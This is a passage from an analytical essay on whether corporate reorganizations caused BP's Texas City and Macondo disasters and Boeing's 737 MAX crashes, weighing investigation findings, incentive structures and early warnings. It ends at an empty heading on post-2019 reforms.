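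Business schools praised the redesign. *British Petroleum, Organizing for Performance at BPX* (Podolny and Roberts, 1998) presents it as a lesson in raising performance. *Performance Management and Learning at British Petroleum (D)* (Podolny and Roberts, 2004) gives BPX part of the credit for BP's profits of $3.98 billion in 1996 and $4.62 billion in 1997. John Roberts, an economist at Stanford, also used BP as an example of good organizational design in his 2004 book *The Modern Firm*. In February 2005, the month before the Texas City refinery exploded, Stanford's business magazine published his article "Organizing for Performance: How BP Did It".

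The timing makes Roberts's judgment look worse than it was. He was studying whether BP had become faster and more profitable, and it had. But a few years of profits can't show whether a company is controlling hazards that kill people once in a decade. Like NASA's contract with United Space Alliance, BP's performance contracts rewarded savings immediately, regardless of any later damage.

Ingersoll and colleagues add that site managers had little incentive to share good practice on risk, since BP paid them for the results of their own site. This seems to contradict Goold, but both may be right, because managers who share advice on what their contracts measure will get better at it, and BP's contracts with its refineries did not measure process safety.

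### Amoco's safety department and the 25 percent target

In 1998 BP had one refinery in North America. After merging with Amoco in early 1999 and buying ARCO in 2000, it had five, including Texas City, which had been Amoco's.

Amoco had managed safety centrally, through a process safety group that reported to a senior vice president and issued standards and guidelines. After the merger, BP dismantled this structure, handed most of the work to the business units and set up voluntary committees where refineries informally shared good practice. Nobody issued or updated Amoco's engineering specifications any more, so its former refineries kept using the old ones. These changes saved BP money, but James Baker's panel, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, thought they left "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence on strategic decisions.

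At about the same time, in 1999, Browne wanted business units to bring their cash costs for 2001 at least 25 percent below the 1998 level, and the head of refining told his managers to treat the target as a directive. The leader of one refinery considered it unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City's managers complied. They cut fixed costs by 23 percent within a year, and a good part of that came from safety and maintenance. They reduced inspection, engineering and supervisory staff, the central training organization and fire drills. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and legal fell by $33 million, or 45 percent, between 1998 and 1999.

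Amoco had already been cutting costs at Texas City for years, with its central safety department still in place, so BP's decentralization alone doesn't explain the refinery's decline. BP's retrospective study found that fixed costs there fell by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999. If 23 percent of the 1998 figure was cut in the final year, Amoco must have removed more than a third before the merger, assuming that the two figures count costs in the same way.

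Attempts to remove the refinery's blowdown drums, which vented flammable material into the air, had also failed. The Chemical Safety Board lists attempts in 1991 and 1993, under Amoco, and two more in 2002, under BP. One of those drums released the fuel that exploded in 2005. Twenty-three people had died at the site in the thirty years before the explosion, and Amoco ran it for most of that time.

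BP denied that budget cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman argued that the company's own accident investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause. That is hard to reconcile with BP's 2002 retrospective study, which described the refinery's problems with integrity and reliability as "clearly linked" to a decade of falling maintenance spending.

Rising spending could also mislead. Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, and according to an industry benchmark the refinery was spending more than others of similar size and complexity. Much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. After seeing the benchmark, managers added a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 percent. Anyone who used the maintenance budget as a leading indicator would have mistaken the increase for an improvement, when the equipment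 was getting worse.

### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall tower. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and the liquid overwhelmed a blowdown drum that had no flare to burn it off. Fuel shot out of the stack, and at 1:20 an idling truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Most of the casualties did not need to be near the unit during the start-up, but managers had allowed occupied trailers close by.

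Managers knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were faulty, but started the unit without repairing them. In more than three-quarters of the start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the transmitter could measure, and nobody reported these episodes. This is the migration that Rasmussen described, in which each shortcut that causes no accident makes the next one look safer.

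The investigators connected this behavior to BP's structure in several ways. The most persuasive link is Texas City's bonus plan, in which cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Until 2003, bonuses also depended partly on how promptly managers completed the corrective work that process safety reviews called for. After BP dropped that measure, the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed the change. Over the same two years, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 to 607 a year, while the refinery reported its best injury rate ever.

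Leadership turnover probably mattered too. Baker's panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. In 2001 BP combined the refinery with four chemical plants into one South Houston complex, then dissolved the complex in 2004. While it existed, the process safety group worked for a shared services department and did not report directly to the refinery's head. In early 2005 consultants from the Telos Group, which had surveyed 1,080 employees, told managers they had never seen an organization change leaders so often in so short a time. The consultants found that people thought it more acceptable to save on equipment maintenance because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

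BP's policy required managers to control the safety risks of organizational change, but managers at Texas City mostly discussed the changes informally. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) later called for rules requiring companies to evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts.

Bad news also dropped out of safety reports as they moved up the company. Business unit leaders were supposed to send an annual safety report to the chief executive, but his subordinates' staffs combined the reports into summaries, and then summarized the summaries. The 2004 summary for refining and marketing reported "real advancements" in safety performance and left out three major incidents at Texas City that had killed three people that year.

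These findings nearly complete the causal path from a structural change to an accident. The merger moved authority, the process safety staff lost standing, managers ran the unit with broken instruments, and it exploded. As in the NASA case, it is unclear whether the old check would have worked, because Amoco's stronger safety department had left the blowdown drums in place. The merger probably made a dangerous refinery more dangerous, and BP had six years after it to fix the refinery.

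### What people could have known by 2005

People inside BP had clear warnings before the explosion at the Texas City refinery. In 2002 the new director of the South Houston complex found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended $235 million in extra maintenance, most of it for storage tanks, docks and utilities rather than the processing units. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors in London reported problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the 35 business units they reviewed. The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

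Even so, late in 2004 refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut in the refinery's budget. The business unit leader objected and got less than half of the cut restored. The refinery had just earned over $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery, so the company was not short of money the way NASA had been.

Outsiders saw none of those documents, but they could read about a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. In 2003 Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported that BP's decentralized management had produced strong differences between sites and had obstructed a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. BP's own inquiry found that staff under cost pressure had stopped asking the right questions. Three BP process safety engineers, one of them from Texas City, published the lessons in 2004.

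Grangemouth was a much better warning than the reorganization of the 1990s. Two years before the Texas City explosion, a regulator had examined an actual failure at BP and named decentralization as part of the problem. Someone who considered both BP's structure and the incidents at Grangemouth had good reason to worry about BP's other refineries, but not to single out Texas City.

It is less clear how unusual BP was. Baker's panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned the rest of the industry that it was "under no illusion" that such weaknesses were limited to BP. But it reviewed only BP's refineries, so it could not say how many companies with the same weaknesses had avoided a disaster.

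### Hayward's restructuring, 2007

After Texas City, BP began to recentralize some authority. It set up a Safety and Operations organization with more auditors, including some from outside the company, and set aside $7 billion over four years for its U.S. refineries and its Alaskan pipelines. One of those pipelines had corroded and spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil in March 2006. Ingersoll and colleagues note that many of the reforms applied only to Texas City or to refining, while Macondo belonged to the exploration and production division.

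Tony Hayward, the head of that division, replaced Browne in May 2007 and announced a restructuring in October. According to Petroleum News' *BP, lagging its peers, restructures* (2007), he blamed BP's poor performance on inconsistency and an organization that had "grown too complex". He folded three business segments into two and promised that managers would listen to front-line staff. International Business Times' *BP's revamp calls for simplifying, cutting costs* adds that BP would cut its management layers from 11 to seven, the same number as Exxon, and adopt more standard procedures, as Exxon had done. BP then introduced an operating management system, a single set of requirements for running its sites.

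BP recentralized only partially. Neil Morton, an oil analyst, pointed out that it had kept its "hub and spoke" structure, in which managers of separate fields competed for capital. Exxon's managers reported mainly to others in the same line of work. Shell had traditionally been even less centralized than BP, though it had been centralizing since the late 1990s. Decentralization alone therefore did not make BP unusual among the big oil companies.

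Hayward pledged to focus on safety "like a laser", but in September 2007 he also told U.S. staff that "assurance is killing us", arguing that too many people were involved in too many decisions. BP's workforce fell from 97,000 in 2006 to 80,300 in 2009. An outsider reading the announcement could not tell which layers of management performed useful checks. Removing layers doesn't necessarily remove those checks, and it might even help bad news reach senior managers. Investors welcomed the announcement, and BP's shares rose 2.4 percent that day.

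Refinery safety citations set BP apart from its competitors in a way that its restructuring did not. Between June 2007 and February 2010, the U.S. workplace safety regulator cited oil refineries for 851 willful violations, 829 of them at two BP refineries, in Texas and Ohio. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because inspectors had a special reason to look hard at BP after 2005. The citations were also little guide to the safety of BP's drilling, so someone who acted on them would have been watching the refineries when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010.

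### Who decided at Macondo

BP held 65 percent of the Macondo project and made the main operating decisions. It leased the Deepwater Horizon and its crew from Transocean and hired Halliburton to cement the well. Only seven of the 126 people on board worked for BP. The rig and its contractors cost about $1 million a day. BP had planned on 51 days at the site, and the blowout on April 20 came on the 80th.

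BP had reorganized its Gulf drilling staff early that year, putting the people who designed the well in a different unit from the people who ran the operation. Several people were new to their jobs. David Sims, the drilling operations manager, had been in his job for 18 days, as had Gregg Walz, who took over Sims's previous post leading the drilling engineers. The vice president for drilling had served three months and the wells manager six. Robert Kaluza, one of BP's well site leaders on the rig, had been in that position for four days.

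A dispute during the last week shows how unclear it was who had the authority to decide. Before cementing the steel pipe at the bottom of the well, the crew had to center it in the hole with brackets called centralizers, so that cement would fill the space around it evenly. BP planned to use six. Halliburton's representative, Jesse Gagliano, ran a computer model and found that at least 21 were needed to reduce the risk of gas flow significantly.

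Walz wrote to John Guide, the well's operations manager, that he was worried about using only six centralizers, and Sims approved an order for more. Guide, who reported to Sims, objected. The extra centralizers turned out to be a type that took longer to fit and might come off and jam in the well. Guide and Walz then agreed to do without them. Gagliano learned of the decision from a colleague on the rig. Guide later testified that no one had considered delaying the job to wait for the right type. Gagliano's formal report, which warned of a "severe" gas flow problem, reached Guide and one of the engineers two days after the decision, and both testified that they had only skimmed it.

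The lead engineer raised a technical concern, the senior operations manager backed him, Guide, a more junior operations manager, objected, and the engineer gave way. This sequence does not clearly show who had the authority to decide. But Guide had technical reasons, and two of the engineers thought the hole was straight enough not to need more centralizers. A team that had worked together for years might have reached the same decision.

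The centralizers may also have made little difference. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) concludes that the cement failed to seal the well, and that the exact reason may never be known. Its summary of what raised the risk includes the small volume of cement, Halliburton's poor cement recipe, and BP's plan to replace heavy drilling fluid before installing another barrier, but not the number of centralizers. The dispute over centralizers is better evidence about BP's management than about the cause of the explosion.

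The lawyers nevertheless concluded that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. BP confused people on the rig by changing the well's design and procedures until the last minute, and it often sent them instructions with too little detail. Its managers had no adequate process for checking whether steps that saved time also added risk. On the day of the blowout, BP's well site leaders misread a pressure test that clearly showed oil and gas leaking into the well.

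All this is consistent with a reorganization having unsettled the team. The inexperience follows almost directly from it, since reassigning jobs puts people in roles that are new to them. But last-minute changes also came from the well, where problems during drilling had left the engineers with a delicate cement job. Without a comparable well drilled by a settled team, nobody can say how much the reorganization added to the confusion.

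### Hopkins: structure creates culture

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on both accidents, argues that a company's structure creates its culture. In his view, what senior managers measure, pay for and give people the authority to do determines how everyone else behaves, so companies are wrong to start by trying to change attitudes and hoping that behavior follows. An engineer whose bonus and next job depend on the leader of a business unit will learn which objections that leader welcomes, regardless of the company's safety slogans. Hopkins therefore wants engineers and safety specialists to report through a chain of specialists that runs outside the business unit to the top of the company.

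This is close to an independent safety check as defined earlier, and it is more hopeful than the Columbia board's view that culture can outlast reorganizations. If Hopkins is right, a company can repair its culture by changing its lines of authority. An outsider could also learn something about the culture from an organization chart, which is much easier to get than staff opinions.

The evidence from Texas City partly supports his argument. The drop in completed safety work after BP changed the bonus formula is about as close to an experiment as this history offers, but it involves one refinery and concerns pay more than reporting lines. The London auditors are better evidence about reporting lines. They worked outside the business units and found the right problems in 2004, but the head of refining could choose how to respond, and he chose a campaign about following safety rules. A check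 of this kind needs the power to stop unsafe work as well as the independence to notice it.

Two cases don't fit the theory well. Amoco had much of the structure that Hopkins recommends, yet it made deep cuts and ran a dangerous plant. In 1999, one refinery leader refused to make the full 25 percent cut, although he had the same kind of job, under the same chief executive, as the managers at Texas City who complied. Structure may make some decisions more likely, but in this case managers could still decide differently.

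Macondo is a harder test of Hopkins's argument, because by 2010 BP had moved some way toward the structure he favors. Before the blowout, it already had central safety auditors, standard procedures and, in the Gulf, drilling engineers in a unit separate from operations. His defenders can reply that the reforms were too new and too weak, since the business units still had most of the power and Walz, despite having a separate unit, apparently lacked the standing to insist. They may well be right, but a reform that makes a company safer in the long run can also make it more dangerous during the handover. An observer who approved of the new reporting lines would have felt reassured a few weeks before the accident, when the change was probably adding to the confusion.

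Another difficulty is that the contractors, which did not share BP's structure, also made mistakes. Some of Halliburton's tests had shown that its cement was unstable, and its managers seem to have done little to supervise the people responsible. Transocean had not adequately trained its crew to detect gas entering a well, and had not told them the lessons of a similar near miss on another job. The implausible explanation that BP's well site leaders accepted for the pressure test came from experienced members of Transocean's crew.

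A strong engineering line inside BP might have demanded Halliburton's test results or overruled the crew's explanation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill faulted BP for supervising its contractors poorly, so Hopkins's remedy is still relevant. But that remedy would have had to work across three companies, and at least two of the failures began in companies that Browne had never reorganized.

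### The reorganizations after the blowout

BP changed its structure again in September 2010. Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* reported that the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, split exploration and production into three units and removed its head, Andy Inglis. He also created a safety division under Mark Bly, with representatives in each business unit who could intervene if they thought the unit's practices fell short of BP's standards. This was closer to Hopkins's recommendation than anything BP had done before. BP also began to review its incentives.

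In November 2012 BP reversed part of this reorganization. Ausick, in *BP Reorganizing Production Operations*, relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that BP was returning to a more decentralized structure and putting the three units back under one manager. The safety division stayed separate. An outsider who tracked only whether BP was centralizing would have raised the alarm, but might not have if they had checked whether the safety division was still independent.

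BP's latest restructuring came on June 9, 2026, when Meg O'Neill, chief executive since April 1, split the company into an upstream business, which produces and trades oil and gas, and a downstream business, which handles refining, pipelines and products. She also abolished BP's low-carbon unit. Blum (2026), in *BP's new CEO Meg O'Neill rips up the energy giant's playbook*, counts three chief executives and three chairmen at BP within three years.

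| Date | Structural change at BP | Where authority moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–92 | Horton cuts headquarters and management layers | Away from the center |
| Early 1990s | Browne gives site managers responsibility for targets in BPX | Away from the center |
| From 1995 | Browne extends the model to the whole company | Away from the center |
| 1999–2000 | Amoco and ARCO mergers; BP breaks up their central safety systems | Away from the center |
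| 2003–04 | Management Framework, then a revision giving group functions more authority | Slightly toward the center |
| 2007 | Hayward cuts layers and standardizes procedures | Mixed |
| Early 2010 | Gulf drilling engineers and operations in separate units | Partly toward engineering |
| Late 2010 | Dudley splits exploration and production and creates a safety division | Toward the center |
| 2012 | BP reunites exploration and production | Partly away from the center |
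| 2026 | O'Neill reorganizes BP into two segments | Unclear |

The table has ten entries in 37 years, even though it leaves out several changes of chief executive and everything that happened within individual sites. Changes were so frequent that almost any accident at BP would have followed a reorganization within a few years. The last large decentralization came about five years before the Texas City accident, while the changes just before Macondo were mixed or moved toward centralization.

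No accident on the scale of Texas City or Macondo has followed the reorganizations of late 2010 and 2012. They look like false alarms, and Dudley's may have improved safety, but that judgment depends on how long a lead time is allowed. Anyone who blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's merger has to allow 21 years, and by that standard it is too early to rule out a link between even the 2010 changes and a future accident.

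## Boeing, 1997 to 2019: the McDonnell Douglas merger and the headquarters move

Boeing's critics mostly blame the 737 MAX crashes on the company's merger with McDonnell Douglas in August 1997 and the headquarters move that followed. In the usual account, finance executives took over a company of engineers, moved its head office away from the factories and built a cheap airplane. The account of the takeover and the move is largely true, but the evidence connecting them to the crashes is weaker than the evidence that organizational changes contributed to the Columbia and Texas City accidents.

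### From the merger to the 737 MAX

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, which had nearly failed as a maker of airliners. Useem (2000) reported in *Boeing VS. Boeing*, a Fortune article, that Boeing took a $1.4 billion charge to close most of McDonnell Douglas's airliner production lines. Yet Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas since 1994, became Boeing's president, second in command to chief executive Phil Condit. Employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money.

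Stonecipher pushed Condit to replace the head of the airliner division in 1998, and several other senior managers left. He recruited a finance chief from General Motors, who taught managers to work out which programs were losing money. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024), Boeing still valued engineering quality, but only after it had met stricter financial criteria.

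In February 2000 the engineers' union began a 40-day strike that delayed delivery of at least 50 airplanes. According to Useem, the union had previously behaved like a debating society. Its members wanted respect and more exciting work as well as better benefits. By then Boeing had cut its workforce from 230,000 to 185,000 and, for the first time since the start of the jet age, had no plans for an all-new airplane.

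Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. Stonecipher retired in 2002 but returned as chief executive in December 2003, after Condit resigned. The Los Angeles Times article *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec* described his earlier campaign to cut operating costs and spending on new airplanes. The Chicago Tribune quoted him in February 2004 as saying that changing Boeing's culture "was the intent". He wanted Boeing to run like a business. He said it was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

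The board removed Stonecipher in 2005 over an affair. Boeing's shares had risen 52 percent during his time as chief executive, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing forces out CEO Stonecipher for affair* (2005). His successor, Jim McNerney, came from 3M and had earlier worked at General Electric. In August 2011, under McNerney, Boeing announced that it would put new engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, and call the new version the MAX.

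Stonecipher had been gone for more than six years by then. Anyone who blames him for the MAX has to argue that he made a lasting change, such as to how Boeing chose and rewarded its managers. That is plausible, but his 2004 boast is evidence only of what he intended.

### Two pages in the House report

The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent about two pages of their report on the merger and the move. They wrote that the two events had been "widely reported" to have shifted Boeing's emphasis from engineering to profit, and that many observers and employees thought this had set the stage for the crashes, but they did not quite make the claim themselves.

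The footnotes to this passage cite newspaper and magazine articles, an encyclopedia, a share-price website and Boeing's published history of itself, but none of the records the committee had collected. This is partly because the committee had asked for records about the MAX, few of which would date from the 1990s. The committee also relied on unnamed current and former employees, who remembered Boeing as an engineer's paradise where production schedules and costs had gradually displaced safety. They may well be right, but they contacted the committee after the crashes, and people who thought Boeing had not changed had little reason to do so.

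William Lazonick, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, plus $17.4 billion on dividends. He argued that this may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis.

The dates don't fit the merger thesis very well. Boeing chose to build the MAX in 2011, before any of these buybacks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017, before some of them. The staff also don't identify a test that Boeing skipped because the money had gone to shareholders. The figures do show that Boeing, unlike NASA, could have paid for much more engineering but chose to return the cash to its shareholders.

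The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could trace NASA's cuts through headcounts and contract terms to fewer inspections, and one office relocation to the engineers who misjudged the foam strike. The House staff's account of the merger lacks comparable evidence. It documents the first step of the causal path, a change in who ran Boeing, but then moves straight to a general decline in culture. It does not identify a reviewer who lost staff or authority because of the merger, so readers cannot assess whether that reviewer would otherwise have stopped MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down on both flights that crashed.

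### What Boeing's employees said before the crashes

Most testimony about Boeing's culture comes from people who already knew about the 737 MAX crashes. The best exception is a study that four academics, Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Patricia Sikora, began in 1996, the year before the merger, and published in 2010 as the book *Turbulence*. Northwest Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011) describes their method. They mailed a survey to about 5,000 workers chosen at random from more than 80,000 in the Seattle area, and repeated it three times over ten years. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups.

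Employees' satisfaction and commitment fell sharply after the merger, and their stress rose. Boeing's combined workforce shrank by about a third in six years. The University of Puget Sound, where two of the academics taught, reported that people who lost their jobs were often happier than those who stayed, and that they were less depressed, slept better and had fewer chronic health problems. Some employees thrived, however, and were glad to see the end of a culture they considered paternalistic and somewhat lazy.

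*Rough Landings*, an excerpt from the book by Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues (2010), described "a culture of fear, distrust and silence" that emerged around the time of the merger and silenced employees who thought Boeing was giving away too much of the work on its new 787. This finding bears most directly on safety, since engineers who keep quiet about a supply contract may also do so about a problem with a sensor. On the MAX, however, several engineers did speak up, and Boeing either dismissed their concerns or failed to deal with them properly.

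Another survey result fits poorly with the merger thesis. *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) followed 525 workers who answered all four surveys. By the last survey, shortly after the company's finances had recovered, most attitudes toward the job and the company had returned to their 1996 level. Some effects on health and family life, both good and bad, lasted.

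This recovery may be partly an illusion, because the most disaffected people had probably left. Employees were also excited about the 787, which had won hundreds of orders and whose worst problems were not yet visible. But if the merger damaged Boeing's culture in a way that led to the MAX failures, either the damage doesn't show up in such surveys or it had mostly healed five years before Boeing chose the MAX's design. Anyone using morale as a leading indicator would have seen cause for concern in 2000 that had largely gone by 2006.

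Even the initial fall is hard to attribute to the merger. Over the same ten years Boeing also computerized its engineering, flattened its management and adopted Toyota's production methods, and the attacks of September 2001 cut demand for airliners. Grunberg mostly blamed a "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs". The academics surveyed only Boeing, so they could not compare it with a manufacturer that had laid off as many people without merging.

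Grunberg and Moore later interviewed three dozen current and retired workers for a second book. *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (Gross, 2015) reported that much of the bitterness they found went back to the merger. Newer employees almost always rated the culture more highly than people who had worked there before 1997, and one saw nothing wrong with profit being the company's main goal. The newcomers may not have known what Boeing had lost, or the older workers may have remembered it too fondly. If the newcomers simply didn't know, surveys will tend to look healthier as workers who remember Boeing before the merger retire.

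### Hart-Smith's paper on outsourcing

In February 2001, L. J. Hart-Smith, an engineer in Boeing's Phantom Works research unit, gave a more specific warning, telling a company symposium in St. Louis that outsourcing could put Boeing out of business. He worked in Long Beach, California, the old home of Douglas Aircraft, which suggests that the conflict was not simply between Boeing engineers and McDonnell Douglas accountants.

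In *Out-Sourced Profits*, Hart-Smith (2001) explained how outsourcing can lead to more outsourcing. A manufacturer that sends work to a supplier also has to write tighter specifications, transport the parts, supervise the supplier and fix assemblies that don't fit. Its accountants can't charge these costs to the outsourced work, which is no longer on its books, so they add them as overhead to the work that remains in-house. That work then looks too expensive, and managers outsource more of it.

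He also criticized return on net assets, a popular measure that divides profit by the value of a company's assets. Managers can raise it by increasing profits or by shedding assets, and selling a factory is quicker than developing an airplane. BP's performance contracts had a similar flaw.

Hart-Smith's main example was the DC-10, on which he said the subcontractors had made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. Douglas had built the older DC-8 almost entirely in one plant, but it changed that policy after McDonnell bought it in an earlier merger. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper had received it well.

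Boeing did the opposite of what Hart-Smith advised. For the 787, it asked suppliers to design as well as build large parts of the airplane, and to carry some of the financial risk. The airplane arrived more than three years late, and by 2015, according to Gross, Boeing had deferred more than $28 billion in production costs. The Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* called Hart-Smith's analysis prescient.

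He correctly foresaw financial trouble. His argument was about Boeing's profits and survival, and the strikers and Fortune's experts had similarly worried in 2000 that the company would become mediocre. Anyone who believed them would have doubted the 787's budget, but would have had no particular reason to worry about the flight-control software of a modified 737. The House staff blamed the problems with that software on assumptions made by Boeing's own engineers. He came closest to that problem when he asked how a company that stops making things will keep the skill to specify them.

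### Airbus, American Airlines and the training rule

The House report is much better on the years after 2010, for which the staff could quote dated emails and internal presentations.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15 percent less fuel. James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees the next month that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He preferred a new small airplane toward the end of the decade. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive called McNerney to say that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets.

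On July 20, 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 airplanes from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally launched. By the end of August, Boeing had commitments from five airlines for 496 of the re-engined 737s. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated that summer that an all-new airplane would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Judging by the cost of the 787, his figure for a new airplane was probably too low.

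Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if simulator training proved necessary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treated the goal of avoiding this training as one of the program's leading principles and found that it affected the design. Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, a backup calculation of the airplane's speed, because it would have added cost and might have led to more training. An engineer had objected to the omission in 2013.

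In December 2015 another engineer asked about MCAS depending on a single sensor. In June 2016 others questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. People inside Boeing had noticed all of these local decisions, and a strong independent safety check should have caught them.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, approve parts of a design on its behalf. In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed them and got more than 520 responses. Thirty-nine percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those said it had happened more than once. They mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of serving both the company and the regulator.

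Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress that 97 percent of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing how to report pressure does not make an engineer independent enough to refuse an approval. These representatives do not meet the definition of an independent safety check, because their pay and careers depended on the company whose work they approved. The survey is probably the best leading indicator in the Boeing case, but Congress got it from a whistleblower, after the crashes.

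Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, gave another early warning. In June 2018 he asked the head of the 737 program to stop the production line because exhausted workers were bypassing procedures. Boeing kept increasing production. The House staff conceded there was no evidence that the problems he described had contributed to either crash.

### Which of these causes needed the merger

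Boeing would have faced some of the same pressures without the merger. American Airlines would have telephoned any Boeing chief executive, and airlines with hundreds of older 737s would still have wanted to avoid simulator training. Re-engining an old airplane was not reckless in itself, and Airbus had chosen to do it without having merged with McDonnell Douglas. However, the A320 sits higher off the ground, so it took the larger engines more easily than the 737 did.

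The pressure on authorized representatives came more from a structural change at the FAA than from the merger. The FAA created its current program for delegating work in 2005, and Boeing joined in 2009. Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA had previously dealt with its staff directly, but under the new program they reported to Boeing managers. 2009 is therefore probably a better date than 1997 for when an independent check on Boeing's designs weakened.

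The best argument for the merger thesis is that the 787 connects the merger to the MAX. On this account, executives who cared mainly about short-term returns outsourced the 787, and its losses made Boeing afraid to design another airplane from scratch, so it stretched the 737 once more and needed MCAS to make the old airframe handle properly with big engines. Hart-Smith predicted the first part of this sequence ten years early. However, the 787 was already years late in January 2011, when Albaugh still wanted an all-new airplane. American's order led Boeing to drop that plan a few months later.

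The merger could also have made it harder for engineers to persuade managers. A manager who has spent his career seeing people promoted for meeting financial targets is likely to hesitate before adding a second sensor that might require pilots to train in a simulator. The documents about the MAX are consistent with this, but any manufacturer behind its main competitor would have produced much the same documents, even without a merger.

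There is even less evidence that the headquarters move contributed to the 737 MAX failures. The theory is that executives in Chicago no longer heard from their engineers in Seattle. But Pierson wrote to Boeing's lawyers in February 2019 that, by their own account, leaders in Chicago had known about the trouble at Renton. He also wrote to Muilenburg and then to every member of the board, so distance did not keep the information from them. In Albaugh's case, corporate headquarters did overrule the airliner division, but a chief executive based in Seattle could have done the same.

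The merger probably made Boeing more willing to choose a cheap derivative of an existing airplane and slower to accept inconvenient engineering advice. But without the merger, Boeing would still have faced the same competitor, customer and regulator in 2011, and might easily have built the same airplane.

### Problems older than the merger

*If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path* (2019), a post on the aviation blog Cranky Flier, argued that McDonnell Douglas made things worse but that Boeing "was already going down that path". Its example was the outsourcing of the 787, which came after the merger and so is not evidence about the years before it, though better examples exist.

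In October 1997, two months after the merger, Boeing had to stop its 737 and 747 production lines for 25 days. Useem traced this to decisions by Boeing's own managers. Ron Woodard, the head of the airliner division, wanted two-thirds of the market and sold airplanes at deep discounts to get it. He then tried to double production while replacing a manual parts-tracking system. The old system dated from the Second World War and assigned the wrong numbers on about 30 percent of drawings. Boeing made its first annual loss in half a century. The old Boeing therefore also had the kind of production pressure that Pierson described in 2018.

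Stonecipher's influence grew because of this failure. The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002) credits him with helping to clean up $3 billion in extra production costs. Condit, an engineer who had led the development of the 777, said he couldn't have done it without Stonecipher. Boeing had already decided it was inefficient before the merger brought in Stonecipher, a tough executive. From 1993 it sent more than 1,500 employees to Japan to study Toyota, and in 1994 it started to replace its parts system.

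Boeing's old engineering culture did not guarantee safe airplanes either. Before the merger, two earlier-model 737s crashed, at Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people in total. Investigators eventually blamed both crashes on the same flaw, a valve that could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way. Boeing's engineers had designed the valve in the 1960s, long before the company began to emphasize shareholder value.

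Weak FAA oversight is a serious rival explanation, particularly for the second crash. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed a month later.

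Outsiders could see the weakness in certification years before the MAX crashes. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after batteries caught fire on two airplanes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates U.S. aviation accidents, reported in November 2014 that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that neither the FAA nor Boeing's authorized representatives had caught them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, many of these findings parallel its own on the MAX. Like the Grangemouth reports on BP, the board's report described an actual failure at the company a few years before the disaster, which made it a much more specific warning than the merger.

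### Reforms since 2019

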